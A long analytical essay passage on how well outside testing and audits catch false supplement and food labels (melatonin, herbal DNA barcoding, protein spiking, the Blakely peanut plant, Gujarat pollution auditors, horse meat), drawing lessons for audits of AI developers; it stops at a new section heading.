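The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Study finds that melatonin content of supplements varies widely* discusses the result in the context of American law, under which supplements face less scrutiny than medicines. But the researchers bought the supplements in Canada, where makers have needed a government licence for such products since 2004. Officials there review the maker's application before sale, which evidently did not keep the melatonin content close to the amounts on the labels. The study is better evidence about approval based on paperwork than about the American act of 1994.

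In 2023, Pieter Cohen, a physician at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, and his colleagues tested melatonin gummies sold in the United States. MedPage Today's *Melatonin gummies may not contain what they claim, lab analysis shows* attributes the study to a 530 percent rise, between 2012 and 2021, in calls to US poison centers about children who had swallowed melatonin. The team started with the 30 brands added in 2021 to a National Institutes of Health database of supplement labels. Science-Based Medicine's *Melatonin quality varies widely* explains that four were unavailable and one did not list melatonin on the product's own label, which left 25.

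Only three of the 25 products contained an amount of melatonin within 10 percent of the label. One had no detectable melatonin, and the other 24 contained 74 to 347 percent of the labeled amount. NutraIngredients' *Wake up call or false alarm?* (2023) gives the range for those 24 as 1.3 to 13.1 milligrams per serving.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the industry's main trade association, objected in *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023) that the study confused products for adults with products for children, but that has no bearing on whether the labeled amounts were right. Its president, Steve Mister, made a better argument in Popular Science's *That melatonin gummy might be stronger than you need*. He said makers often put in a little extra because they must supply at least 100 percent of the labeled dose. That could explain a gummy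 at 115 percent, but not one at 74 or 347 percent.

Mister's argument does show that the choice of margin matters. Both studies counted a product as wrong if it was more than 10 percent off in either direction, whereas the FDA's limits for food mostly apply in one direction. *Validated UHPLC Methods for Melatonin Quantification Reveal Regulatory Violations*, a 2025 paper on melatonin sold in the European Union, gives enough detail to try several rules on the same products. The first 22 it lists from registered pharmacies and drug stores held between 40 and 182 percent of the labeled amount. Eight were within 10 percent of the label, and 16 were within 20 percent. A rule requiring at least the full labeled amount would also pass eight, but a different set of eight that includes the product at 182 percent.

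Doses can also vary from one capsule to the next. *Application of Liquid Chromatography Coupled to Mass Spectrometry in Quality Assessment*, a 2022 study, tested supplements of tryptophan, an amino acid. Most held between 70 and 90 percent of the labeled amount, and the worst held 55 percent. The best product averaged 100.45 percent, but its capsules ranged from 174 to 251 milligrams, which the researchers attributed to poor mixing. Despite this variation, the product would almost certainly pass the FDA's composite test.

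Cohen and other colleagues tested 57 sports supplements in 2023, each listing one of five plant compounds that makers promote for athletic performance. They found none of the listed compound in 23 of the supplements, and only six contained within 10 percent of the labeled amount.

### Are supplements worse than other food?

The error rates look far higher than those for Nutrition Facts panels, but the tests differ in what they sampled and in what they counted as wrong:

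| Products | How the testers chose them | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 packaged foods, US, 1996 | At random from shops | Outside the FDA's limits | 9% of nutrient values |
| 1,651 foods, US, 2000–2006 | Often because something looked wrong | Outside the FDA's limits | 24% of products |
| 31 melatonin products, Canada, 2017 | From ordinary shops | More than 10% off, either way | Over 71% of products |
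| 25 melatonin gummies, US, 2023 | New brands in a federal database | More than 10% off, either way | 88% of products |
| 57 sports supplements, US, 2023 | Listed one of five plant compounds | More than 10% off, either way | 89% of products |

Cohen's team chose to test melatonin because poison centers were recording cases involving children, but within that category they tested the brands that the database listed. Erland and Saxena tested what the local shops sold. Neither study singled out suspicious brands, so 88 percent is a fair estimate for new melatonin gummies in 2021, by a strict rule. It is weak evidence about vitamin C tablets, and none of these studies drew a random sample of the whole supplement market.

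Supplement labels are still probably less accurate than ordinary food labels. A gummy with no melatonin or a sports supplement without its main ingredient would fail under any margin of error. Small doses are also harder to get right. Three milligrams of melatonin is a thousandth of the weight of a 3-gram gummy, so a mixing fault that would hardly change the sugar content can double the dose.

### What a certification seal covers

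A supplement maker that wants to show its label is accurate can pay for an outside check. The two best-known American programmes belong to the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit that writes quality standards for medicines, and NSF, a nonprofit that writes health standards and certifies products against them. USP inspects the factory and its records. It tests samples for contaminants and for the identity and amount of the ingredients, and checks whether tablets break down properly. Later it buys certified products in shops and tests them again. NSF also checks contents and contaminants, and its Certified for Sport programme screens for substances that sports bodies ban. Neither programme certifies that a supplement improves health.

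The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises people buying melatonin to look for the "USP Verified" mark. This is sensible because USP has tested the claim on the bottle. It also later buys the product to check it again, which makes it harder for a company to send in one carefully made sample and then sell a worse product.

But the certified products aren't representative of the rest of the market, because makers choose whether to apply and know more about their own factories than anyone else does. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 products in a market have false labels. If 40 percent of the makers with accurate labels apply, but only 5 percent of those with false labels do, the certifier receives 320 accurately labeled products and 10 falsely labeled ones. It would find a false-label rate of 3 percent, compared with 20 percent in the whole market and 28 percent among the 670 products whose makers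 didn't apply.

A missing seal doesn't prove much either, since 480 of those 670 products have accurate labels. AI developers that invite outside evaluators are also volunteers, so a good result for them would not show that other developers' disclosures are accurate.

### New York tests herbal supplements for DNA

In the best-known attempt by a state to check supplement labels, New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman told GNC, Target, Walgreens and Walmart in February 2015 to stop selling certain store-brand herbal supplements. He relied on state law against deceptive practices and false advertising, not on the 1994 act. The Attorney General's office will also enforce New York's RAISE Act.

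His office had bought six kinds of herbal supplement from each retailer, in shops around the state, and hired James Schulte, a biologist at Clarkson University, to test them by DNA barcoding. The laboratory extracts DNA from a sample, makes many copies of a short stretch that differs between species, and compares its sequence with a library of sequences from known plants. Schulte ran five tests on each of 78 samples, 390 in all.

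The New York State Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Asks Major Retailers To Halt Sales Of Certain Herbal Supplements* reported that 21 percent of the tests found DNA from the plant named on the label. The figure was 41 percent for Target, 22 percent for GNC, 18 percent for Walgreens and 4 percent for Walmart. In 35 percent of the tests, Schulte found some other plant, such as rice, wheat, asparagus or a houseplant. If those two groups don't overlap, about 44 percent of the tests found no plant DNA. The total of 390 tests makes the study look bigger than it was, because testing one bottle five times reveals little more about the market than testing it once.

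The release described barcodes as an "unbiased, reproducible method of species identification". That is reasonable for a fresh leaf, but many of these products were heavily processed. To make an extract, a manufacturer soaks the plant in a solvent, keeps the chemicals that dissolve and discards most of the rest, including most of the DNA. Heat and filtering can break up what remains. A standard barcode is about 700 DNA letters long, as Science-Based Medicine's *Questions about DNA barcoding* notes, and a laboratory can't read it from shorter scraps. The same article points out that barcoding can't measure how much of an active ingredient a product contains, or even whether the ingredient is there.

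Critics made this objection as soon as the letters went out. NutraIngredients-USA's *GNC, Walgreens, Target and Walmart sent cease and desist letters* quoted industry experts who called the action "uninformed", "inappropriate" and "premature", and reported that the office had not published its data. The critics were right about the chemistry, although they had money at stake.

The failure rate alone doesn't show an official how many products are fake, because genuine products that have lost their DNA also fail the test. Suppose that 80 of 100 products are genuine, that 70 percent of the genuine ones are extracts with no readable DNA, and that none of the 20 fakes contains the labeled plant. The test then fails 56 genuine products and all 20 fakes. That total of 76 is close to the 79 percent of New York's tests that did not find the labeled plant, but nearly three-quarters of the failures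 are genuine products. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 products are fakes and that half of the genuine ones have lost their DNA. The test fails 75 products, almost the same number, although half the market is fraudulent instead of one-fifth.

The results for individual herbs hint that some products failed because they had lost their DNA in processing. No ginkgo or St. John's wort from the four retailers showed its own DNA, and makers mostly sell those herbs as extracts. Garlic, which is often just dried and ground, passed consistently at GNC and nearly so at Target. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ginkgo is also expensive enough to be worth faking.

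The evidence for unlisted plants was stronger, since rice DNA in a sample comes either from rice in the bottle or from contamination. Rice powder is a common and harmless filler, but undeclared wheat is a danger to people with a wheat allergy, even if barcoding can't show how much of it a bottle contains.

### The GNC settlement

GNC settled the following month. The New York State Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Agreement With GNC To Implement Landmark Reforms* (2015) gives the terms, which covered more than 6,000 stores nationwide. GNC agreed to use DNA barcoding within 18 months to confirm the identity of every plant used in its herbal supplements, "prior to processing". The office in effect conceded most of the critics' point, because it had based its accusations on DNA tests of finished products and now required testing of the raw plants, where the method works.

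GNC also agreed to test randomly for the eight most common allergens and to post signs explaining what an extract is. Twice a year it would report to the office which plants it had authenticated, which laboratories had done the work, and which materials it had rejected. The office could get further documents without a subpoena. Barcoding aside, this was a considerable gain, because the office would now see test records that a maker normally shows only to an FDA inspector who asks.

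The office acknowledged that GNC had followed the FDA's manufacturing rules and argued that the rules were too weak. Tod Cooperman, president of the testing company ConsumerLab.com, said in the same release that companies may "choose their own tests and set their own standards". The office also fairly pointed out to those who wanted chemical tests instead of DNA tests that other substances, natural or synthetic, can resemble an herb's chemistry closely enough to pass. A careful check would test the raw plant's DNA to identify the species and chemically analyze the finished capsule to see what it contains.

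### The research behind the case

Schneiderman's announcement cited *DNA barcoding detects contamination and substitution in North American herbal products*, a study from the University of Guelph in Canada (Newmaster, Grguric and colleagues, 2013). The researchers tested 44 products from 12 companies and reported that most contained plants not listed on the label. Within weeks of the study's publication, the American Botanical Council, a nonprofit that studies herbal medicine, called for its retraction (PR Newswire, *Science group says article on DNA barcode analysis of herbs is flawed*). The council argued that the researchers had mistaken ordinary fillers for contamination and ignored the loss of DNA in processing.

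Steven Newmaster, the botanist who led the study, also had a business interest in the result. A 2022 investigation by the journal Science found that he and a colleague had set up a company in 2012 that did DNA barcoding and sold purity certifications for labels. They incorporated a second, Tru-ID, about a week after submitting the paper, which declared "no competing interests". After New York's action, at least three large supplement makers hired Tru-ID and adopted its certifications. Newmaster said he had never made money from his businesses.

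In June 2021 eight scientists, including Paul Hebert, who pioneered DNA barcoding, sent the university a 43-page letter alleging that data behind the 2013 paper and two others were missing, fraudulent or plagiarised. Newmaster denied the allegations. A co-author of one of the other papers, on forest plants, had already asked the university to investigate in 2020, without success. The journal retracted that paper in 2021, according to NutraIngredients' *Journal retracts DNA barcoding paper that sparked 2015 NYAG herb investigation* (2024).

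The university's first committee cleared Newmaster of misconduct in 2022, despite "many shortcomings" and "a pattern of poor judgement" (NutraIngredients, *U of Guelph clears Newmaster of misconduct*, 2022). A later inquiry concluded that he had probably made up data; Science Integrity Digest (2024) lists the journal's report on it. BMC Medicine retracted the supplement paper in its *Retraction Note* (2024), citing the university's evidence of fabrication. Newmaster and three co-authors disagreed with the retraction.

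*Timeline* (Daniells, 2026), a look back at the case written for the supplement trade press, treats the retraction as having undermined New York's investigation. The retraction did undermine the reasons for starting it, but it does not concern the tests Schulte ran himself on his own samples. Those tests were weak because they couldn't tell an extract from a fake. Critics had pointed out this problem in 2013, and it would have been just as serious if Newmaster's data had been flawless.

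### How to raise a protein score without adding protein

DNA barcoding made some honest makers look dishonest. The standard test for protein errs in the other direction, because a cheat can pass it.

Laboratories seldom measure protein directly. They measure nitrogen, which proteins contain and which fat, sugar and starch don't. Protein is about 16 percent nitrogen by weight, and 1 ÷ 0.16 is 6.25, so:

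protein = nitrogen × 6.25

The FDA's labelling rules allow this calculation. It works well for ordinary food, with small adjustments for some kinds, but it assumes that nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein. Many cheaper substances also contain nitrogen, and the test credits them as protein too:

| Substance | Nitrogen by weight | "Protein" the test reports per gram |
|---|---|---|
| Typical protein | 16% | 1.0 g |
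| Glycine, a cheap amino acid | 18.7% | 1.17 g |
| Creatine, a sports supplement | 32% | 2.0 g |
| Melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics | 66.6% | 4.2 g |

A whey powder's label might promise 24 grams of protein in a 30-gram scoop. The test measures nitrogen and multiplies it by 6.25 to estimate protein, so 24 grams of whey protein, which contains 3.84 grams of nitrogen, gives a result of 24 grams. A dishonest maker could use only 16 grams of whey protein, which contains 2.56 grams of nitrogen, and supply the missing 1.28 grams with 6.9 grams of glycine. The test would still report 24 grams. Because that is 100 percent of the label value, the powder would pass even the FDA's strictest limit, the one for added nutrients, although the customer gets a third less protein than the label says.

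The trade calls this protein spiking, or amino spiking. Glycine is safe to eat and occurs naturally in protein, so the harm to customers is mainly financial, and some have sued.

Melamine caused far more harm. In 2007 it turned up in wheat gluten that a Chinese supplier had sold to American pet food makers, and many cats and dogs died. In 2008 Chinese milk suppliers turned out to have been watering down milk and adding melamine to hide it. If a supplier adds half a litre of water to a litre of milk containing 32 grams of protein, each litre of the mixture contains about 21.3 grams. Adding about 2.6 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back to 32 on a test that estimates protein as 6.25 times the nitrogen content. Around 300,000 children fell ill after drinking formula made from such milk, many with kidney stones, and six babies died.

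The nitrogen test was a good guide to protein as long as nobody had a reason to add nitrogen from other sources. Once buyers used the test to accept or reject milk, suppliers had a reason to add it, and everyone knew how the test worked. Public AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a developer can train a model on the questions and raise its score without making it much more capable.

There are two better tests. A laboratory can add an acid that makes protein clump and settle, then measure the nitrogen left in the liquid, where melamine and free amino acids remain. It can also measure each amino acid separately and look for far more glycine than whey contains. Both take more work than a single nitrogen reading, and a laboratory has to think of using them.

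In June 2026 Ken Paxton, the Attorney General of Texas, opened an investigation of the protein powder industry after tests by two independent groups, Consumer Reports and the Clean Label Project. The concern is heavy metals, not protein content, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas investigates protein powder manufacturers following heavy metal reports* (2026). Consumer Reports tested 23 products and found about nine times as much lead, on average, in plant-based powders as in those made from dairy protein. The industry answers that the amounts are well below federal limits, according to Munson's *Texas Attorney General Launches Protein Powder Investigation* (2026). In New York the two sides argued over whether the test worked, but here they are arguing over how much lead is too much.

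### When an outside test exposed a false label

The outside tests that worked measured what the label claimed. Melatonin is a single chemical that survives manufacturing, so the researchers could compare the milligrams in the gummy with the milligrams on the label. For herbs and protein, testers measured something that usually accompanies the claimed ingredient. Those tests failed when processing, for herbs, or cheating, for protein, meant that one could be present without the other.

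The melatonin researchers also looked for substances that the labels did not mention. Erland and Saxena tested for serotonin, a brain chemical related to melatonin, and found it in 26 percent of the products they analyzed. Cohen's team tested for cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis, and found 31.3 milligrams of it in the gummy that had no melatonin. A laboratory that measured only melatonin would have missed both. The nitrogen test did detect the melamine in Chinese milk but counted it as protein, and the fraud came to attention because infants fell sick.

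The melatonin researchers and Schneiderman's staff also didn't need the makers' help to get the products. They bought what any customer could buy, so no company could prepare a special batch for them. USP gets the same protection by buying certified products from shops.

Other people also need to be able to check the tester. In 2020, seven years after Newmaster's paper came out, his collaborator uploaded 126 DNA records for it to a public database. Other scientists could then see that a product listed as the laxative senna had a sequence from a different plant, and that some sequences contained the same errors as ones other researchers had submitted earlier. According to *Science*, experts who examined sequences from a later paper by Newmaster's group found that those labeled as Indian sarsaparilla, a medicinal plant, nearly matched the bacterium *E. coli*. The group attributed this to contamination.

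## Peanut plant audits and horse meat tests: two kinds of outside check

Anyone can buy a bottle of melatonin and send it to a laboratory. A company that buys peanut paste in bulk has a harder job, because it needs to know what happens inside its supplier's plant. It usually relies on a third-party audit, in which a firm that is neither the buyer nor the regulator visits the plant and scores it. In 2008 two such firms gave high scores to a peanut plant in Georgia that was shipping food contaminated with salmonella. In January 2013 Irish officials announced that they had found horse DNA in beef burgers sold in shops, and two of the factories that made the burgers held audit certificates.

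### The peanut plant in Blakely

The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanut butter, peanut paste and chopped nuts to larger companies, which used them in products from crackers to ice cream. Kellogg required an annual audit of PCA's plant in Blakely, Georgia, but PCA chose and paid the auditor. It used the American Institute of Baking (AIB International), whose auditor Eugene Hatfield had asked the plant's managers for their business in 2007. The New York Times reported this in March 2009, in an article that Marler Clark, a law firm representing victims of food poisoning, republished as *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009).

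Hatfield visited in March 2008. The managers knew he was coming, and he had less than a day to audit a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He asked for more time, but PCA agreed to pay for it only in future audits. He confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products for contamination but did not ask to see any salmonella results. His report of 27 March rated the plant "superior", with 910 points out of 1,000, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009).

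The price helps explain the short visit. This was a standard audit of manufacturing practices, which cost about $1,000. Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* notes that AIB also sold a more thorough audit for $20,000 to $30,000. The FDA spent about $8,000 to inspect a plant.

In January 2009 investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to PCA. The Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* reports nine deaths and more than 700 cases in 46 states, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected to more than 22,000 cases in all. FDA investigators inspected the Blakely plant from 9 to 27 January. According to *Preview of FDA Form 483 Inspectional Observations of Peanut Corporation of America*, by the food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler, they recorded 12 occasions on which a private laboratory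 working for PCA had found salmonella in the company's products. PCA had the products retested, allegedly got a negative result, and shipped them.

Several other people had looked at the plant before the FDA did:

| Who checked Blakely | Who paid | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé's own auditors, 2002 | Nestlé, a possible customer | No plan for hazards such as salmonella; rodent droppings and insects; Nestlé rejected PCA as a supplier |
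| AIB, March 2008 | PCA | "Superior", 910 out of 1,000 |
| NSF Cook & Thurber, April 2008 | American International Group, an insurer | 91 out of 100, with nearly two dozen "minor" problems |
| Georgia's agriculture department, 2008 | The state, partly on contract to the FDA | Minor problems |
| FDA, January 2009 | The federal government | Salmonella in the company's own test records |

The Nestlé result comes from a March 2009 House hearing, covered in *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009). Nestlé's auditors also visited PCA's plant in Plainview, Texas, in 2006 and found similar problems. AIB later rated that plant "superior" as well, according to Supermarket News.

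Members of Congress blamed the conflict of interest, which probably mattered, but who paid for the audits doesn't fully explain the results in the table. PCA did not pay the insurer's auditor, whose score was almost the same as AIB's. The insurer had its own reason to accept a good score, since it then sold PCA a policy covering the cost of recalls. Georgia's inspectors had nothing to sell and also missed the salmonella. Nestlé's auditors did best, perhaps because they worked for the company that would have had to recall its own products, though they visited Blakely six years earlier and the plant may have changed.

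Kellogg and other buyers also relied on certificates of analysis, documents that accompany a shipment and summarise its laboratory results. These certificates closely resemble the test summaries in a system card. PCA's managers sometimes fabricated them, stating that food was free of pathogens when nobody had tested it or when tests had found pathogens. In September 2014 a federal jury convicted the company's president, Stewart Parnell, and his brother Michael, a food broker, of conspiracy, fraud and the sale of misbranded food. A judge later sentenced Stewart to 28 years in prison and Michael to 20. Mary Wilkerson, who had managed quality assurance at Blakely, received five years for obstructing justice.

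Even if Hatfield had asked for the results, the company might have shown false ones. An official at a private auditing firm told a colleague in February 2009 that even the FDA "had to really pry" to get the extra results, according to a statement that SooToday published. But these audits were supposed to include a review of the supplier's microbial test results, a Kellogg spokeswoman said in an article quoted by Perishable Pundit. Asking can at least catch a company that hasn't prepared a lie. An auditor who confirms that an AI developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, but doesn't read the results, would learn about as much as Hatfield did.

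The advance notice gave PCA time to prepare. A former manager told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that workers thoroughly sanitized the plant only before AIB's yearly inspection, and that it was "a mess" again within a few weeks.

A widely quoted email is weaker evidence of advance notice than it looks. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the hearing, read out the email, in which Hatfield told the plant's manager, "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor". Stupak linked it to the "superior" rating. AIB's president, James Munyon, replied that the email concerned an audit planned for early 2009, which never took place. The date supports Munyon, because Hatfield sent the email on 22 December 2008, nine months after the rating.

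### The cantaloupe farm

Much the same thing happened in Colorado two and a half years later. In July 2011 an auditor gave the packing plant at Jensen Farms a "superior" rating, 96 out of 100. The same auditing firm had rated the plant "superior" the year before. Within weeks of the July audit, people were falling ill from listeria on the farm's cantaloupes. Listeria is a bacterium especially dangerous to older people and pregnant women. Meat+Poultry reports that the bacterium infected 146 people in 28 states and killed 30.

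Jensen Farms hired a large auditing company, PrimusLabs, which subcontracted the visit to a smaller one, Bio Food Safety, according to the public radio station WRVO (2012). The auditor graded the farm only on basic industry standards, not on the FDA's guidance for fresh produce (CIDRAP News, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). A House committee also found that the farm had bought used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and the FDA later cited that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak. Some of this account comes from the owners, who had a motive to shift the blame.

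The salmonella results at Blakely were in the company's files. The auditor at Jensen Farms could see the equipment but scored it against a checklist that left out the FDA's advice.

Lawmakers also pointed to PrimusLabs' pass rate, which Food Safety News gives as 97 percent. At that rate, a pass carries little information unless serious hazards are rare. If ten of 100 farms have a serious hazard and 97 of the 100 pass, at least seven hazardous farms have passed. A pass then lowers a buyer's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 10 percent to about 7 percent at best.

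### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

In these cases, we can't separate the effect of the auditor's pay from everything else that went wrong. An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to isolating that effect. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and changed the terms on which auditors worked at randomly chosen plants.

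Gujarat had required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reported the readings to the regulator. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), though proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

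The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made several changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
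- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end they also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The results for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, show how the shading worked. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within it, but the back-checks put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean:

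| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor, paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as complying. The new terms cut that by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their managers expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

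Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no better work, and without random assignment, an auditor subject to back-checks would still want a reputation for leniency. The experiment also shows little about the effect of advance notice, because auditors in both groups arranged their visits with the plants beforehand and only the back-checks were unannounced.

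Duflo and colleagues studied audits of factory smoke, not food safety, and they warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers that someone else could check by measuring again a few days later. Hatfield doesn't seem to have made anything up. AIB pointed out that he was on salary, so he earned no commission for a lenient score, although audits brought in nearly half of AIB's income. Gujarat's audit reports also went to a regulator that had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment, while a food audit goes to the supplier and its customers.

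Still, I know of no better evidence on the general point.

The same firms, using the same instruments, reported different readings depending on who hired them and whether anyone might repeat the measurements. Illinois law will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the state faces the same choice about who picks and pays the auditor.

### The industry's reply

Munyon called AIB's inspections a "time-proven invaluable management tool", according to Baking Business. The industry argues that most audits find real faults, that plants then fix them, and that the public hears only about the failures.

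Reporters and congressional staff started from outbreaks and worked back to the audits. This is an extreme form of targeted sampling, so it can't show how often audits fail. AIB inspected more than 10,000 sites in a year. The Times found several other examples of failed audits, including a California meat company that passed 17 audits in 2007 while its workers were using forklifts to push sick cows to slaughter. Even a long list of such cases would be compatible with a low failure rate.

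There is also some evidence that auditors find faults. Munyon pointed out that both private auditors at Blakely had recorded mould, maintenance problems, a risk of cross-contamination and a lack of leadership in quality assurance. At Nebraska Beef, auditors found many problems in the months before an *E. coli* outbreak in 2006.

There is less evidence that companies then fix the faults. Federal officials found that Nebraska Beef had not carried out its auditors' recommendations, and the company disputed that it was to blame for the outbreak. At Blakely, Hatfield recorded faults but still awarded 910 points, so a buyer who looked only at the score would have missed them. The cleaning before each AIB visit was an improvement, but it lasted only a few weeks. To show that audits make food safer, someone would have to compare audited plants with similar unaudited ones, or repeat a random share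 of audits as Duflo and colleagues did.

AIB later changed its guideline to at least two days for each inspection and expanded what inspectors look at, including plans for controlling hazards.

### Horse in the burgers

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) found horse meat without visiting any factories, by testing beef burgers, ready meals and salami on sale in shops for the DNA of cattle, pigs and horses. According to FSAI (2013), the method could detect very small amounts of DNA. Minced meat still contains plenty of the animal's DNA, so the test avoided the problem that spoiled New York's tests of herbal extracts.

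The FSAI announced the results on 15 January 2013. Ten of the 27 beef burger products contained horse DNA, and none of the ten listed horse on the label. ShelfLife's *FSAI survey finds horse DNA in some beef burger products* (2013) reports that 23 of the 27 contained pig DNA.

Nine of the ten burgers that tested positive had horse DNA only at very low levels, according to the UK Food Standards Agency's notice in the University of Reading's *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013). Traces like these could come from shared equipment. The tenth burger, sold by the supermarket chain Tesco, was roughly 30 percent horse, which is too much for careless cleaning to explain. The next day an Irish processor recalled 10 million burgers, according to Pogatchnik's *Ireland recalls 10 mln burgers on horsemeat fears* (2013).

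The Irish Times' *Horse DNA found in third of burger products surveyed* names two Irish plants, Liffey Meats and Silvercrest Foods, that made some of the burgers that tested positive. Both held certificates under the audit standard of the British Retail Consortium, a trade association for shops. The consortium suspended the certificates only after the DNA results came out, according to The Grocer's *Horse meat*.

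European governments then tested their own markets, and repeated the exercise in 2014. The European Commission published the totals:

| Tests for horse DNA in beef products | Tests | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official tests, 2013 | 4,144 | 193 | 4.66% |
| Food companies' own tests, 2013 | 7,951 | 110 | 1.38% |
| Official tests, 2014 | 2,622 | 16 | 0.61% |

Officials also ran 3,115 tests for phenylbutazone, a painkiller that vets give to horses, and found it in 16 samples. European safety agencies judged the risk to consumers to be low.

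The fall from 4.66 to 0.61 percent is too large to be chance and probably reflects deterrence, since meat buyers across Europe now knew that officials were looking for horse. Canadian companies seem to have become similarly careful with trans fat once the government began monitoring it. But a horse DNA test detects only horse, so a supplier who switched to another cheap meat would have passed in 2014. The rates are also rough estimates for the European market, because each country ran its own share of the tests and some ran more than the Commission had recommended, as EUbusiness notes.

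The companies' own tests found horse less than a third as often as the official ones. New Food's *No horse meat found in latest industry and EU testing* reports an even lower rate for British companies, with 47 positives in 50,876 tests, or about one in 1,100. The gap is a reason not to treat a company's tests of itself as an estimate of the whole market, however many it runs, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. Companies may have tested more products that nobody had reason to doubt, or tested after dropping the worst suppliers.

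### Unannounced audits

After the horse meat scandal, the British government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, to review the country's food supply networks. *Elliott review into the integrity and assurance of food supply networks* (Elliott, 2014), the final report, recommended unannounced audit checks, among other measures. The government accepted all of the recommendations on the day of publication (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2014).

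The British Retail Consortium, which owned the audit standard, reviewed it after the scandal and decided to leave it unchanged, but gave auditors extra guidance on traceability. Its compliance manager, Karen Betts, said that if people are determined to hide fraud it is "very difficult to pick that up in a standard audit" (Food Manufacture's *Food safety won’t be helped by hygiene audits* (2013)).

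Betts was probably right about standard audits, but surprise visits solve only part of the problem. An unannounced auditor at Blakely would have seen the mess that the managers cleaned up for AIB. A surprise visit would have done much less about horse meat, because frozen blocks of horse and beef look much alike, and a clean factory with tidy paperwork can mince either. The auditor would still have to take a sample or trace the meat to its source.

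### Evidence in the packet and evidence in the files

Like the melatonin researchers, the Irish officials took their samples from shops, so they did not need the makers' cooperation. They also had no contract with the makers to lose. At Blakely, Hatfield depended on PCA for access, time and documents, and PCA limited the time and withheld the documents that mattered.

Buying and testing the product works better for some claims than others, though. Horse meat that makes up 30 percent of a burger mix is in nearly every burger from the batch, so one packet is enough. Salmonella is spread unevenly. If one sample in 20 from a contaminated lot contains the bacteria, a laboratory testing a single sample will miss it 95 percent of the time. PCA's retests proved little for the same reason, since even after a first sample tested positive, a second from that lot would come back negative 95 percent of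 the time.

A shop test did play a part in the peanut case. Minnesota's agriculture department found the outbreak strain in an open jar of King Nut peanut butter, which PCA had made, but officials were already looking for the source of an outbreak by then. Before anyone fell ill, the best evidence was the positive results in PCA's files, and finding them required someone with the right to demand the records and a reason to read them.

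## Private suits: POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola, consumer class actions, and who could sue an AI developer

A lawsuit is one way to obtain the kind of records that the auditor at Blakely never asked to see. Once a judge lets a case go forward, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, a stage called discovery. Private plaintiffs also don't have to wait for a regulator to act, which matters when the FDA tests only a few hundred products a year. But they first need a law that allows the suit, and for food labels, finding one has often been harder than buying and testing the product.

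### Who may sue over a food label

Only the federal government can enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A shopper who finds a label that violates the act can complain to the FDA but can't sue the maker under the act.

The Congressional Research Service's *Juice Labeling and Pom Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* explains that businesses can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law of 1946, over a false or misleading description of someone else's product, including one on a label. The business must show that the statement deceived a substantial part of its audience or tended to, that the deception affected what people bought, that the product crossed state lines, and that the business was likely to lose sales or goodwill because of it. A court can order the defendant to stop, and can award the plaintiff its own lost profits or the defendant's profits from the deception. Ordinary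 shoppers can't sue under the Lanham Act, because courts require a commercial injury.

Shoppers sue under state consumer protection laws instead, mostly in California and New York. They usually argue that the label led them to pay more than the product was worth. One person's loss may be 50 cents, too little to justify a lawsuit, so lawyers bring a class action on behalf of everyone who bought the product. If two million people each overpaid by 50 cents, the claim is worth $1 million. The lawyers normally take a share of whatever they recover, so they have a reason to choose products that sell in large numbers.

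### Half a teaspoon of pomegranate juice

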